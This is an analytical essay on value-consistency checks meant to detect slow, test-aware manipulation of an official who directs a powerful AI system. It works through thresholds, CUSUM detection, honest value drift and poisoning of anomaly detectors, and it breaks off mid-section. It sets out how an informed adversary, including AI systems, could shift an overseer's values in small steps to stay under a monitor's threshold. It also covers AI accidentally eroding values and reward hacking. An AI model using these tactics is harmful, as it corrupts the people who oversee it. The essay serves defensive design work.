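# Gradual and test-aware manipulation of a decision-maker's values, and whether any check can detect it

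## What a value-consistency check is and what an informed adversary knows

A value-consistency check compares a person's present values with a reference and flags suspicious differences. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of the work in that field aims at systems that do what their operators want, which protects very little if somebody can change what the operators want. The check addresses this gap by looking for signs of such a change.

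Consider a hypothetical official who directs a powerful AI system on behalf of a government. Once a month she answers the same questions about her values. One asks how much weight her decisions should give to the interests of dissenters, people who oppose the government she serves, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (as much as anyone else's). In her first four months she answers 71, 68, 73 and 70. Two years later she answers 45. She may have learned something about the job, she may have slept badly, or someone may have been manipulating her, and it is hard to tell which from her answer.

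### Why anyone would attack her values

Much of the case for worrying about her comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* in 2018. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page still lists the post among the most relevant on the subject.

Dai's first problem is accidental corruption. An AI system that tries to help may give people power or put them in new situations faster than their moral judgement can adapt. While searching for what they like best, it may find options that exploit a weakness in their values, and when they ask for moral arguments, it may produce one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. The official's system might learn which draft policies she approves readily. If the harsh drafts happen to be tidier, she will see more of them, and after a year of signing them she may think less of dissenters than she did, even though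 nobody planned this.

The second problem is deliberate manipulation. When many AI systems serve different owners, each owner gains by moving other people's values in a convenient direction. Dai thinks the attacker has the easier job. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the new values, and an AI system can learn from that signal. The defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for doing so. In the discussion under the post, he adds that some targets are much easier to defend than others. Someone who is certain of her values can tell her AI system to block every message that might change them, but someone who thinks she still has something to learn would give up that learning by doing so. The official thinks she still has something to learn, so freezing her answers at 70 would be a poor defence.

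Both problems rest on a comparison with machine learning. Trained systems often fail under distributional shift, when inputs no longer resemble those in training. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that was trained in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office. Trained systems also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to produce a wrong output. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of either fault. He came to suspect that people behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs and badly all around it, though he had once thought of human failures as something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. If the region is that small, the official's adversary would only have to lead her a short way outside what she knows.

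The evidence for the strong version is thin. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, reported that images built to mislead computer vision models also affect people, and he named targeted manipulation by AI as one of his largest fears. But those findings are about perception, and a person may misperceive a doctored photograph and still have quite stable views about dissenters. Experiments in which AI advice shifted people's moral judgements are more relevant, but a shift in some judgements is little evidence of how small the safe region is.

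One researcher in the discussion thought the analogy was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they do and don't know, which should help them notice when an input is misleading them. Explicit reasoning has also worked in conditions very different from those humans evolved in, while image classifiers fail on pictures that barely differ from their training data. Dai agreed in part, saying that intuition and reasoning check each other and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But sometimes both err in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, or one is so confident that it overrides the other. He guessed that this safeguard works against most human manipulators but would fail against a much stronger optimiser.

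Another researcher, who worked on getting AI systems to try to do what their operators intend, accepted that people have inputs on which they behave badly but asked what else the analogy contained. The details of the problem and the possible solutions seemed quite different from those in machine-learning security. This is probably the most useful comment in the exchange for anyone designing a check. Engineers can copy a classifier, run it a million times and retrain it on whatever fooled it. Nobody can do that to the official, and retraining her is what the check exists to prevent. But she has a diary, colleagues who remember her, some memory of why she used to answer 70, and the power to refuse a meeting. The analogy gives reason to expect that weak points exist and that a determined searcher will find some, but it offers much less guidance about remedies.

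A third commenter doubted that the idea made sense. On this view, a classifier that labels a panda a gibbon is wrong about the panda, but it is unclear what the official is wrong about when she answers 45, because the values are her own. Dai replied that a value learned in childhood from familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one produced by a cosmic ray striking the brain, but he admitted that he had no definitive answer. Someone else argued that if people can recognise the situations in which their values misfire, they are in effect immune, and if they can't, the problem has no solution.

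The dilemma leaves out time and other people. The official may notice nothing in March but be startled in December when a colleague shows her last year's answers. A value-consistency check makes the same kind of comparison. It needs a reference point, such as last month's answer or a fixed early record, but no theory of which values are correct. As a result, it cannot by itself distinguish corruption from moral improvement.

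### Two errors, and two ways through

A small model makes the comparison exact. Write $v_t$ for the weight the official really gives dissenters in month $t$, and $y_t$ for the answer she writes down. Then

$$y_t = v_t + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is measurement noise, the variation in her answers that comes from mood, wording and carelessness while her values stay put. The check has a reference point $r$ and a threshold $c$, and it raises a flag whenever $|y_t - r| > c$.

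Such a rule can flag an official whom nobody has manipulated (a false alarm) or pass one whom somebody has (a miss). Changing the threshold to make one error rarer makes the other more common. Suppose her noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points and is independent from month to month, and the reference is a well-established 70.

| Threshold | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a sudden 10-point change at the next answer | Same, for a 20-point change |
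|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4.6% | 43% | 50% | 98% |
| 15 points | 0.3% | 3% | 16% | 84% |
| 20 points | under 0.01% | under 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

As the third column shows, the strictest rule would put an innocent official under suspicion nearly every other year. With twenty officials in the scheme, there would be an inquiry most months. An inquiry may suspend an official's authority at a bad moment, which might suit a rival as well as converting her would. People who have sat through a dozen groundless inquiries also stop taking the next one seriously.

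The table describes a single abrupt push, but a patient adversary can move her gradually instead. Suppose each check compares her answer with last month's, and the adversary moves her by two points a month. She goes from 70 to 46 in one year, and to 22 in two. Each month's change is too small to stand out from the noise, and each check is correct that she is about where she was a month earlier.

The adversary's other way past the check is to get the official to endorse the change. Most sensible schemes would not punish her for changing her mind, so after a flag somebody would ask whether she stands by the new answer and why. The question is meant to clear honest changes, such as a move from 70 to 85 after reading a prisoner's memoir. But an official who has been manipulated will also be cleared if the adversary has given her reasons that she accepts on reflection, whether her answer has moved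 by four points or forty.

Goodhart's law underlies both routes. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. In its basic form, it holds that a measure stops tracking what it was chosen to track once someone optimises against it. If a health ministry judges hospitals by how soon a nurse first speaks to each patient, hospitals will post a nurse at the door without shortening the wait for treatment. Issawiki pairs the law with reward hacking, in which an AI system collects its reward without doing the intended task, but marks the pairing as speculative.

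Before the adversary arrived, the official's score rose and fell with her values because nobody had a reason to hold it steady while changing her mind. The adversary does have that reason. She might come to believe that most people who oppose the government are criminals and therefore don't count as dissenters. She would then still honestly answer 70, even though her decisions would change a great deal.

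### Why designers assume that the adversary knows the check

A value-consistency check should be designed on the assumption that the adversary knows how it works. Security engineers have long treated ciphers this way. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers, the best known of which is the second, that the method must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The reference page *Kerckhoffs' Principle* also quotes a shorter version by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, "The enemy knows the system." Security should rest on the key alone, because an army can change a key overnight but would lose any protection that depended on the machine's secrecy once the enemy captured one.

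The same reasoning appears in AI safety research. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which the research organisation FAR AI published in 2023, considers a main AI system that might exploit a weakness in a helper system used to train or evaluate it. The essay distinguishes three levels of information the main system may have about the helper. In the black-box case, it has only a general idea of how evaluation tends to work. In the gray-box case, it can also query the helper and see the outputs, and in the white-box case it has the helper's weights and source code. The essay warns against relying on obscurity at any of these levels.

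The grades apply to the official's case with a little adjustment. A black-box adversary knows that officials like her undergo some monthly review. A gray-box adversary can try out changes, perhaps on a less important official in the same scheme, and see which ones lead to an inquiry. A white-box adversary knows the review's questions, reference point and threshold.

It is prudent to plan for the last of these. The official and the people who administer the questions see the same ones every month, and the AI system that sorts her mail has probably seen them too. A scheme that can suspend a public official will also need written rules, very likely in law, and even unpublished rules are hard to keep from a well-funded rival. An informed adversary is someone who wants to change the official's values and knows which checks are in use and how they work.

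The analogy with cryptography is imperfect in one respect, because a cipher's security rests on a small secret, the key, and a questionnaire that never changes has no such secret. Designers can try to create one, for example by drawing the questions at random, but how much that helps is a separate question. The informed adversary knows the rule and can compute the threshold precisely, but he can still misjudge how the official will respond to a particular argument, and he can't predict next month's noise any better than she can.

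### How much, and at what rate of false alarms

An informed adversary can fool the check, because any rule that tolerates five points of noise will let through a change of one point. A check that misses nothing is just as easy to design, since it only has to flag every official every month. Neither fact helps anyone decide whether to adopt a scheme.

The useful question fixes the false-alarm rate first and then asks how far the adversary can get. Call the answer the undetected displacement: the total change in values that an adversary can cause without raising an alarm above the agreed false-alarm rate. For a period of $T$ months it is

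$$D_T(\alpha) = \max_{a}\; \left|\,v_T^{a} - v_T^{0}\,\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_a(\text{alarm by } T) \le \alpha + \varepsilon.$$

Here $a$ ranges over everything the adversary might do, given full knowledge of the rule. The official's values end up at $v_T^{a}$ under that campaign and would have ended up at $v_T^{0}$ without it. If honest drift alone would have taken her from 70 to 65 and she finishes at 45, the adversary has displaced her by 20 points rather than 25. The designers accept a probability $\alpha$ of at least one false alarm over the period. The formula includes a small margin $\varepsilon$ because almost any push makes an alarm slightly more likely. Without it, the formula would often return zero for a check that allows substantial displacement in practice.

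The middle row of the table has a threshold of 15 points, a fixed reference of 70 and a yearly false-alarm rate of about 3%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, an adversary who pushes the official in January and holds her there has to get past twelve answers and can move her a little under 3 points. One who waits until just before the December answer has to get past only that answer and can move her about 7. The formula takes the maximum over plans that include both of these, so 7 is the figure to report. If the reference is instead last month's answer, and the threshold is reset to give the same monthly false-alarm rate, the slow campaign of two points a month moves her 24 points in the year and adds only about one percentage point to the chance of an alarm.

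Both results assume that the official's values would otherwise have stayed the same and that her noise is 5 points. If her noise is 10 points, and the designers widen the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate the same, the December adversary gets 14 points.

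## Measuring how much values change without manipulation

The official's figures so far are based on the assumption that her answers vary by about 5 points when nothing has happened to her values. Designers would have to measure the actual variation before setting a threshold. They will keep investigating honest people if they guess too low, and miss large changes if they guess too high.

Her own record is too short to show reliably how much her answers vary without manipulation. Her first four answers (71, 68, 73 and 70) have a standard deviation of about 2 points, but a 95% confidence interval for the true figure runs from about 1 to 8. Suppose the designers assumed the true figure was 2 and allowed a difference of 6 points between one answer and the next. If it were actually 5, they would flag her about two months in five, even without manipulation.

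They also need to know what the variation consists of. Some of it is measurement noise, which they can reduce by asking more questions. The rest is honest drift, which is change from experience, argument and age without anyone manipulating her. Asking more questions would measure this drift more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

### Asking the same people twice

The simplest way to estimate noise is to repeat a question before people's values have had time to change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) did this in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* with 288 online participants, nearly all British. The participants read six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can cause one death to save five people, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. Six to eight days later, they rated the same stories with the characters' names changed.

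On the average dilemma, 49% of participants changed their rating the second time, and those who did moved by nearly two points. About 14% crossed the midpoint, switching between thinking the person should act and thinking she should not. Only 5% of participants repeated their ratings on all six dilemmas. The average correlation between the two rounds was 0.66, where 1 would mean the first ratings predicted the second perfectly.

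Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, these results imply a standard deviation of roughly 27 points for the difference between two answers to one dilemma, or about 19 points of noise in each answer. That is nearly four times the 5 points assumed for the official. Part of the gap arises because the smallest possible change on a seven-point scale is 17 points out of 100, and because people earning a dollar per round have less reason to be careful than an official whose authority depends on her answers. Even so, 5 points looks too low for a single question.

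The researchers brought 241 participants back for a third round to test whether they had changed their answers because they had thought about the dilemmas. Changes made for that reason should mostly have lasted, but the observed changes generally didn't, and people who had shifted once were more likely to shift again. About 16% of participants reported changing their minds about at least one story after thinking or talking about it, and they accounted for only about a sixth of the shifts. These self-reports are weak evidence because people are often wrong about their own reasoning. The failure of the shifts to last is stronger evidence, and most of the change over a week seems to be noise.

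People also change their answers when forced to choose between two options. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, answers changed 10–18% of the time, though the samples were small.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study on the same subject, analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice every time. Participants changed their answers to these six around 6–20% of the time, and did so more often when the two patients' advantages were hard to weigh against each other. The true range may be higher, because only about a third of those who passed the attention checks finished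 three sessions, and those who stay may well be more consistent than those who drop out.

### Separating noise from honest drift

Two answers can't show whether a difference is noise or drift, but a longer series can, at least in principle. Suppose that the official's noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and that her values also wander at random, by steps with standard deviation $\tau$ each month. Then the difference between two answers $h$ months apart has variance

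$$\operatorname{Var}(y_{t+h} - y_t) = 2\sigma^2 + h\tau^2.$$

Noise adds $2\sigma^2$ to the expected squared difference between two answers regardless of the time between them, while drift adds more as that time grows. Three monthly answers are therefore enough, in principle, to estimate both. Subtracting the average squared difference at one month from the squared difference at two months gives an estimate of $\tau^2$.

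In practice this fails badly for one person. With noise of 5 points and drift of 1 point a month, the expected squared difference is 51 after one month and 52 after two, and nobody could tell those apart from a short record. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that even with large samples, three-round estimates of noise can be very imprecise, and can be heavily biased if people change slightly differently from how the model assumes.

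Surveys that follow many people for years give a better idea of how much values normally change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Its panels answered three times, about two years apart. If changes last, a person's third answer should resemble the second more than the first, but if answers vary around a fixed baseline, the first two should predict the third equally well. Most of the observed change looked like temporary variation around a fixed baseline.

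Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, treated each question in each panel as a separate case. Of 536 cases, a fixed baseline was the better fit for 71% and lasting change for 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. The method can't show how many individuals changed for good, so a case that fits a fixed baseline may still include a few people who did. For the official, an odd answer will usually correct itself, so it makes sense to ask again before doing anything else.

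Basic values, such as the importance a person attaches to security or to helping others, show a similar pattern over longer periods. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven rounds in twelve years. The average rank correlation, which measures whether people keep their places relative to one another, was 0.53 between neighbouring rounds and 0.44 between the first and the last. Most of the change in rank therefore appeared within one to three years, as would be expected if much of it was noise, and the next decade added only a little. The importance people attached to power was the least stable of the nine values, at 0.38, which is a problem for anyone checking officials. Rank correlation also cannot be used to detect a change that everyone makes together.

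How much values change also depends on age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that values kept changing until about age 40. It used two German panels, one of 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years and another of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. As people grew older, they cared more about the welfare of others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. A designer should expect more unmanipulated change in an official of 30 than in one of 60, and should expect some of it to follow a consistent direction. An official who comes to care more about public order in her thirties may give dissenters less weight without anyone having manipulated her.

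How much drift to allow is still unsettled. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that only a handful of studies have followed adults' values over time, most of them for three years or less. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, challenges the view that lasting change is rare after the formative years and cites evidence of change after major life transitions. Taking charge of a powerful AI system for a government is presumably such a transition, but no panel has tracked people who have done it.

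### From noise to a threshold

Suppose the designers do establish that the official's noise is 5 points, and that drift over a month is small enough to ignore. If they compare her latest answer with last month's, both answers contain noise. The difference between them has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}.$$

About 5% of cases in a bell curve fall more than two standard deviations from the centre, so a threshold of 14 points gives a false alarm in about 5% of checks. Over twelve independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. Monthly comparisons aren't quite independent, because one strange answer in June affects both the May–June comparison and the June–July one. False alarms therefore tend to come in pairs, which lowers the chance of at least one in a year to nearer 40%.

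These figures also assume that everyone's answers are equally noisy. Under the same 14-point threshold, an official with noise of 3 points would raise a false alarm about once in a thousand checks, and one with noise of 7 points about once in six. The second official might hold her values just as firmly but use the slider less carefully. A threshold fitted to each person is fairer, but it requires a long record of her answers and confidence that nobody was manipulating her when she gave them. Otherwise the effects of manipulation could count as normal for her.

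### What a flag is worth

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds tolerable until one asks how many flagged officials somebody has actually manipulated. Take 1,000 officials, of whom an adversary has manipulated 1%. If the check catches 80% of those ten, it flags eight. It also flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 people. The probability that a flagged official is a manipulated one is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.14.$$

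So about six out of every seven inquiries would concern someone nobody had manipulated. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. The share of false alarms depends heavily on how common manipulation is, which nobody knows. If an adversary had manipulated 10% of officials, 64% of flags would be correct, but fewer than 2% would be if he had manipulated one in a thousand.

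Asking flagged officials again a week later makes the flags much more reliable. If the second round has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first round's, about six of the manipulated officials and two or three of the others will fail both times, so a double flag is right about 72% of the time. However, requiring two failures means missing nearly four of the ten manipulated officials instead of two. Repetition also doesn't help clear an official who has honestly changed her mind, since she will give her new answer both times.

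The 80% detection rate is also optimistic. With noise of 5 points and a threshold of 14, the check catches 80% of manipulated officials only if the adversary has moved them by about 20 points since their last answer. If he has moved them by 2 points, it flags 5.7% of them, compared with 4.8% of officials he has not manipulated. A flag would then raise the probability that an official has been manipulated from 1% to about 1.2%.

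### What to ask about

Designers can measure what the official says her values are, how she decides invented cases, or what she does in office. Stated values are by far the quickest to measure, since a monthly questionnaire takes a few minutes. They are also the easiest to coach, because anyone who knows that she used to answer 70 can remind her to keep giving that answer.

Invented cases make the right answer harder to guess than direct questions do. Instead of asking the decision-maker how much weight dissenters deserve, an examiner might describe a banned march, a risk of violence and a police request, and ask what she would permit. A coach would have to prepare her for many combinations of such details. The test's designers can estimate from her choices how much each consideration matters to her, as Keswani and colleagues did by fitting a statistical model to each participant's 60 choices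 per session.

Detecting a moderate change in the decision-maker's values takes many cases. Easy cases reveal little, because she would decide them the same way after the change. Close cases are more sensitive, but people also decide them differently from week to week. Suppose she sides with the dissenters in 80% of fairly close cases and an adversary brings this down to 70%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the examiners would need about 290 such cases before the change and 290 after it. With 60 before and 60 after, they would have about a 25% chance.

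Practice can also change how people decide. Some of the kidney participants relied on fewer considerations in later sessions. They may have been tired or have worked out what they thought, and the researchers could not tell which from the choices alone. An official's first few sessions would therefore make a poor baseline.

Answers about invented cases also don't seem to be more stable than answers about general statements. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared sacrificial dilemmas with two standard moral questionnaires and found about the same stability on three measures. The choice between the two formats should probably depend on cost and the risk of coaching.

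Conduct in office is the hardest thing to coach, because it is usually what the adversary wants to change. If he trains the official to treat dissenters exactly as she did before, he gains little, unless he is saving her for one important decision. There is also some evidence that changes in behaviour mean more than changes in attitude. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in social behaviour, such as church attendance, were more likely to last than changes in private attitudes. But these were people's reports of their ordinary habits, which differ from an official's decisions.

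Conduct takes a lot of work to assess. Real cases differ from month to month, so experts must judge whether this year's refusals were harsher than last year's or merely concerned more dangerous marches. An adversary who influences which cases she receives can distort that comparison. A clear pattern also emerges only after she has made the decisions. A sensible scheme would probably ask her quick questions often, review a sample of her real decisions less often, and treat a disagreement between the two as a reason to look closer.

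The designers must also decide whether to combine the answers. Suppose the questionnaire has ten questions, each with independent noise of 5 points. If they apply the 14-point threshold to every question separately, they will flag about 40% of honest officials each month. To bring that back to 5%, they would have to raise each threshold to 20 points. If they average the ten answers instead, most of the noise cancels and the threshold falls to 4.4 points. But an adversary who cares only about the official's view of dissenters could then move that one answer by up to 44 points before the average reached the threshold.

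Checking both the average and each question has surprisingly little downside. Thresholds of 5 points on the average and about 21 on each question keep the combined false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The threshold on the average guards against a broad change, and the thresholds on each question guard against a large change on one subject, but neither would catch a change of 10 points on one question.

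### The room that normal variation leaves

The designers have to tolerate normal variation in whatever they measure, and an informed adversary can hide a change of about that size. With noise of 5 points and a 14-point threshold, he can move the official by nearly 5 points between two answers while adding only 5 percentage points to the chance of an alarm. If her answers were as noisy as ratings of a single dilemma, and the designers raised the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%, he could move her by about 18 points at the same added risk.

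Averaging about fifteen such questions would bring the largest broad change that could go undetected back to 5 points, but only if the errors were independent. They won't be if a bad night's sleep affects all her answers. However many questions are used, the check must still allow for honest drift. If the answers of officials her age normally move by a few points a year, a change that an adversary makes at that pace will look like ordinary ageing.

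## Choosing what each answer is compared with: how small steps add up

An adversary who can hide one small change can make another the next month. The check's reference point determines whether those changes ever add up to something it can detect.

The effect is easiest to see without measurement noise, so suppose the official's answers match her values exactly. The campaign of 2 points a month brings her from 70 down to 22 in two years. The designers flag any difference of more than 14 points, the threshold they chose for monthly comparisons.

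### Four rules and one slow campaign

If each answer is compared with last month's, the difference is always 2 points and the rule never flags it. This measures only how fast her values are changing, not how far they have moved in total, so a bolder adversary could shift them by up to 14 points a month without being flagged.

A moving average reaches further back, but it can still miss the campaign. Suppose the designers compare each answer with the average of the previous twelve. As her answers fall, the average falls too, with a lag. Once the campaign has run for a year, the previous twelve answers are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 24 points above the current one, so their average is 13 points above it. That gap is one point too small to trigger a flag, and it stays the same for as long as the campaign lasts.

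A longer window helps against this particular campaign. With a 24-month average, the difference reaches 15 points in month 9. But for a window of $k$ months and a steady step of $s$ points a month, the difference settles at $s(k+1)/2$, which an informed adversary can calculate as well as the designers can. Against the 24-month window, he slows to 1.1 points a month and still moves her 13 points a year, indefinitely.

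If each answer is compared with a fixed early record, no pace is slow enough for him to keep moving her without raising a flag. The official's answer is 14 points from her original 70 in month 7 and 16 points away in month 8, when the rule raises a flag. If he halves his speed, the flag comes in month 15. However slowly he goes, he can't move her more than 14 points from where she started without raising a flag.

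The last of the four rules adds up evidence over time. Ewan Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954 as a way of inspecting factory output. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the usual one-sided form. Adapted to the official, it is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a level $h$. Here $x_t$ is how far the month's reading has fallen, and $k$ is an allowance that the rule subtracts every month so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. The sum can't go below zero, so a long quiet period earns no credit against a later fall. To watch for rises as well, the designers would run a second sum in the other direction.

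The result depends heavily on what $x_t$ measures. Suppose the allowance is 2.5 points and the alarm level is 20. If $x_t$ is the change since last month, each month contributes 2 minus 2.5, which is negative, and the sum never leaves zero. If $x_t$ is the distance below the fixed record, it grows quickly:

| Month | Distance below 70 | Distance minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
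| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 18 |
| 6 | 12 | 9.5 | 27.5 |

The alarm comes in month 6, two months earlier than under the plain fixed-record rule. The first version fails completely, even though the monthly changes add up to the total distance, because it subtracts the 2.5-point allowance from each monthly change. That allows 30 points of change a year, whereas subtracting the allowance from the total distance allows only 2.5 points in all.

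| What the rule uses | First flag | Her value by then |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's answer | never | 22 after two years |
| Average of the previous 12 answers | never | 22 after two years |
| Fixed record of 70 | month 8 | 54 |
| CUSUM of monthly changes | never | 22 after two years |
| CUSUM of distance from the fixed record | month 6 | 58 |

So the choice of reference matters more than how the small steps are added up. Even the crudest rule, if it compares each answer with a fixed reference, catches gradual manipulation that a sophisticated statistic misses entirely when its reference moves.

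### What the running sum is worth once there is noise

The allowance and the alarm level above aren't arbitrary. In lecture notes for engineers, Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives the rule from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Take one hypothesis on which the official is still at her record and another on which she has moved by $\delta$ points. With bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a reading at distance $x$ changes the logarithm of the ratio by

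$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\left(x - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

The allowance is therefore half the shift that the designers most want to catch, or 2.5 points for a shift of 5. When the noise is 5 points and the running sum is 20, the answers since the sum was last zero are about 55 times as probable if she has moved by 5 points as they are if she hasn't moved.

In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain that a plain threshold does worse because it judges each answer alone and ignores the earlier ones. This matters most when the change is small. The difference is large in the official's case. If her noise is 5 points, her record is exactly right, and both rules watch only for falls, the average number of months before an alarm is roughly as follows.

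| Lasting fall in her values | Plain 14-point threshold | CUSUM (allowance 2.5, level 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 390 | 340 |
| 2.5 points | 93 | 27 |
| 5 points | 28 | 8 |
| 10 points | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 points | 1.1 | 1.7 |

With a similar rate of false alarms, the CUSUM detects a 5-point fall in eight months, while the plain threshold takes more than two years. The plain threshold is better only for a very large fall. This fits the theory, since Xie and colleagues report that a plain threshold has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens.

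For delay, the CUSUM is very hard to beat. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, recounts how he first posed the problem in terms of the worst case. He fixed the average time to a false alarm, then let the change arrive at the worst moment, after the least helpful run of data, and asked which rule had the shortest average delay. In 1971 he proved that Page's rule comes arbitrarily close to the best possible, in proportion, as false alarms become rarer. When they are rare, and the designers have tuned the rule to the right shift, the delay is approximately

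$$\frac{\ln A}{\delta^2 / 2\sigma^2},$$

where $A$ is the average time to a false alarm. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than five months to the delay for a 5-point shift, which is cheap. Halving the shift multiplies the delay by four.

Lorden's worst case is a good starting point because an informed adversary would choose when to act. But the theorem assumes that values jump once, to a new level that the designers have specified, and stay there, and an adversary doesn't have to change them that way. Leaving noise aside again, he can hold the official $d$ points below her record for $m$ months as long as $m(d - 2.5)$ is no more than 20. He can therefore shift her by about 4 points for a year, or by 22.5 points for a single month, which is more than the plain threshold would allow. Designers who fear a single corrupted decision as well as gradual manipulation should run both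 rules and raise each threshold a little to offset the extra false alarms.

Both also depend on the record being accurate. The average of the official's first four answers would typically be wrong by about 2.5 points, and that error is permanent, unlike the noise in a monthly answer. If it puts the record 2.5 points too high, the CUSUM treats her as having already fallen, and the average time to a false alarm drops from 28 years to about 27 months. Averaging a year or two of early answers would be much safer, but it would also give an adversary that long to manipulate her before the record is complete. If he had already manipulated her when the record was taken, the checks would flag her recovery.

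### A detector that learns from what it accepts

Computer security researchers have studied moving references for much longer than people have studied how to check officials. Normal network traffic changes with the time of day and the software in use, so a detector with a fixed baseline would soon be useless. Many detectors keep updating their baseline from the traffic they let through, and an attacker can exploit this by sending his own traffic.

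*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out how far such an attacker can get against one of the simplest detectors. The detector keeps the average of the data points it has accepted. It rejects any new point farther from that average than a fixed tolerance, and otherwise adds the point and recomputes the average. The attacker knows all of this, and nobody checks his points by hand. He wants to move the average far enough that the detector will accept a harmful item it would now reject.

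His best plan is to place each point just inside the tolerance, on the side towards which he wants the average to move. A point nearer the middle would move the average less, and the detector would reject one farther out. He then does the same again from the new average. Measure distance in units of the tolerance, and suppose that the detector starts with $n$ innocent points. If it keeps every point it has ever accepted, then the first hostile point is one of $n+1$ and moves the average by $1/(n+1)$, the next moves it by $1/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ hostile points the total is

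$$\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \;\le\; \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

Nelson and Joseph had analysed this full-memory case in 2006, and it was reassuring, because each hostile point counts for less than the one before. The main contribution of Kloft and Laskov is the case where the detector holds only $n$ points at a time and discards one whenever it accepts another. Every hostile point then moves the average by the full $1/n$, and the total is

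$$\frac{i}{n}.$$

With $n = 100$ and $i = 500$, the attacker can move a full-memory detector by at most 1.79 tolerances, but he can move a fixed-window detector by 5. Moving the full-memory detector by 5 tolerances would take about 14,700 points instead of 500.

The formula for the fixed window is exact if the detector discards a point equal to the current average, and holds on average if it discards one at random. Kloft and Laskov treat discarding the oldest point as essentially equivalent. Progress is still linear in that case, but in the long run it is about twice as fast, because the oldest points are the farthest behind. The official's twelve-month average also discards its oldest point, so with a tolerance of 14 points, an adversary can move her by up to 2.15 points a month, compared with the 1.17 given by $i/n$.

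The window is also vulnerable under a more sophisticated policy, which discards the stored point most similar to the new one to keep the collection varied. In simulations with 100 stored points and 500 hostile ones, the average still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when each point had more dimensions. Kloft and Laskov then tried the attack on recorded web requests, using 250 innocent requests and one example from each of 20 classes of real exploit, and found that it again progressed at a steady rate.

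A check with full memory would compare each of the official's answers with the average of all her earlier ones. Suppose she has given 24 monthly answers before the adversary arrives. He would need about 41 months to move that average by one tolerance of 14 points, and nearly 13 years to move it by two. The check slows him enough to be useful, but it never stops him, whereas a fixed record would. Her answers can also be up to 14 points beyond the average at any time.

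The comparison is imperfect because the attacker in the theorem writes the data himself. He can put a point exactly at the edge of the tolerance, hundreds of times a day. The theorem also gives him control of everything the detector learns from, and weaker attackers face much tighter limits. The official's adversary has to change a person, who answers only twelve times a year and may ignore him or react against him. He also can't hold her at the edge, because measurement noise would push about half of her answers over it. The bounds therefore overstate what he can do. But they understate the harm, because the hostile points in a network attack are only a means of getting one bad item accepted later, while each of the official's intermediate answers may report a real change in the values she is already using to make decisions.

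Evidence from more complicated detectors is more encouraging. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested gradual poisoning on detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and pumps. Their detector was a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings and flags those it reproduces badly. Operators periodically retrain it on recent readings that raised no alarm. An attacker who can falsify a sensor's readings feeds the detector slightly wrong values, waits for the retraining, and then makes the values a little more wrong.

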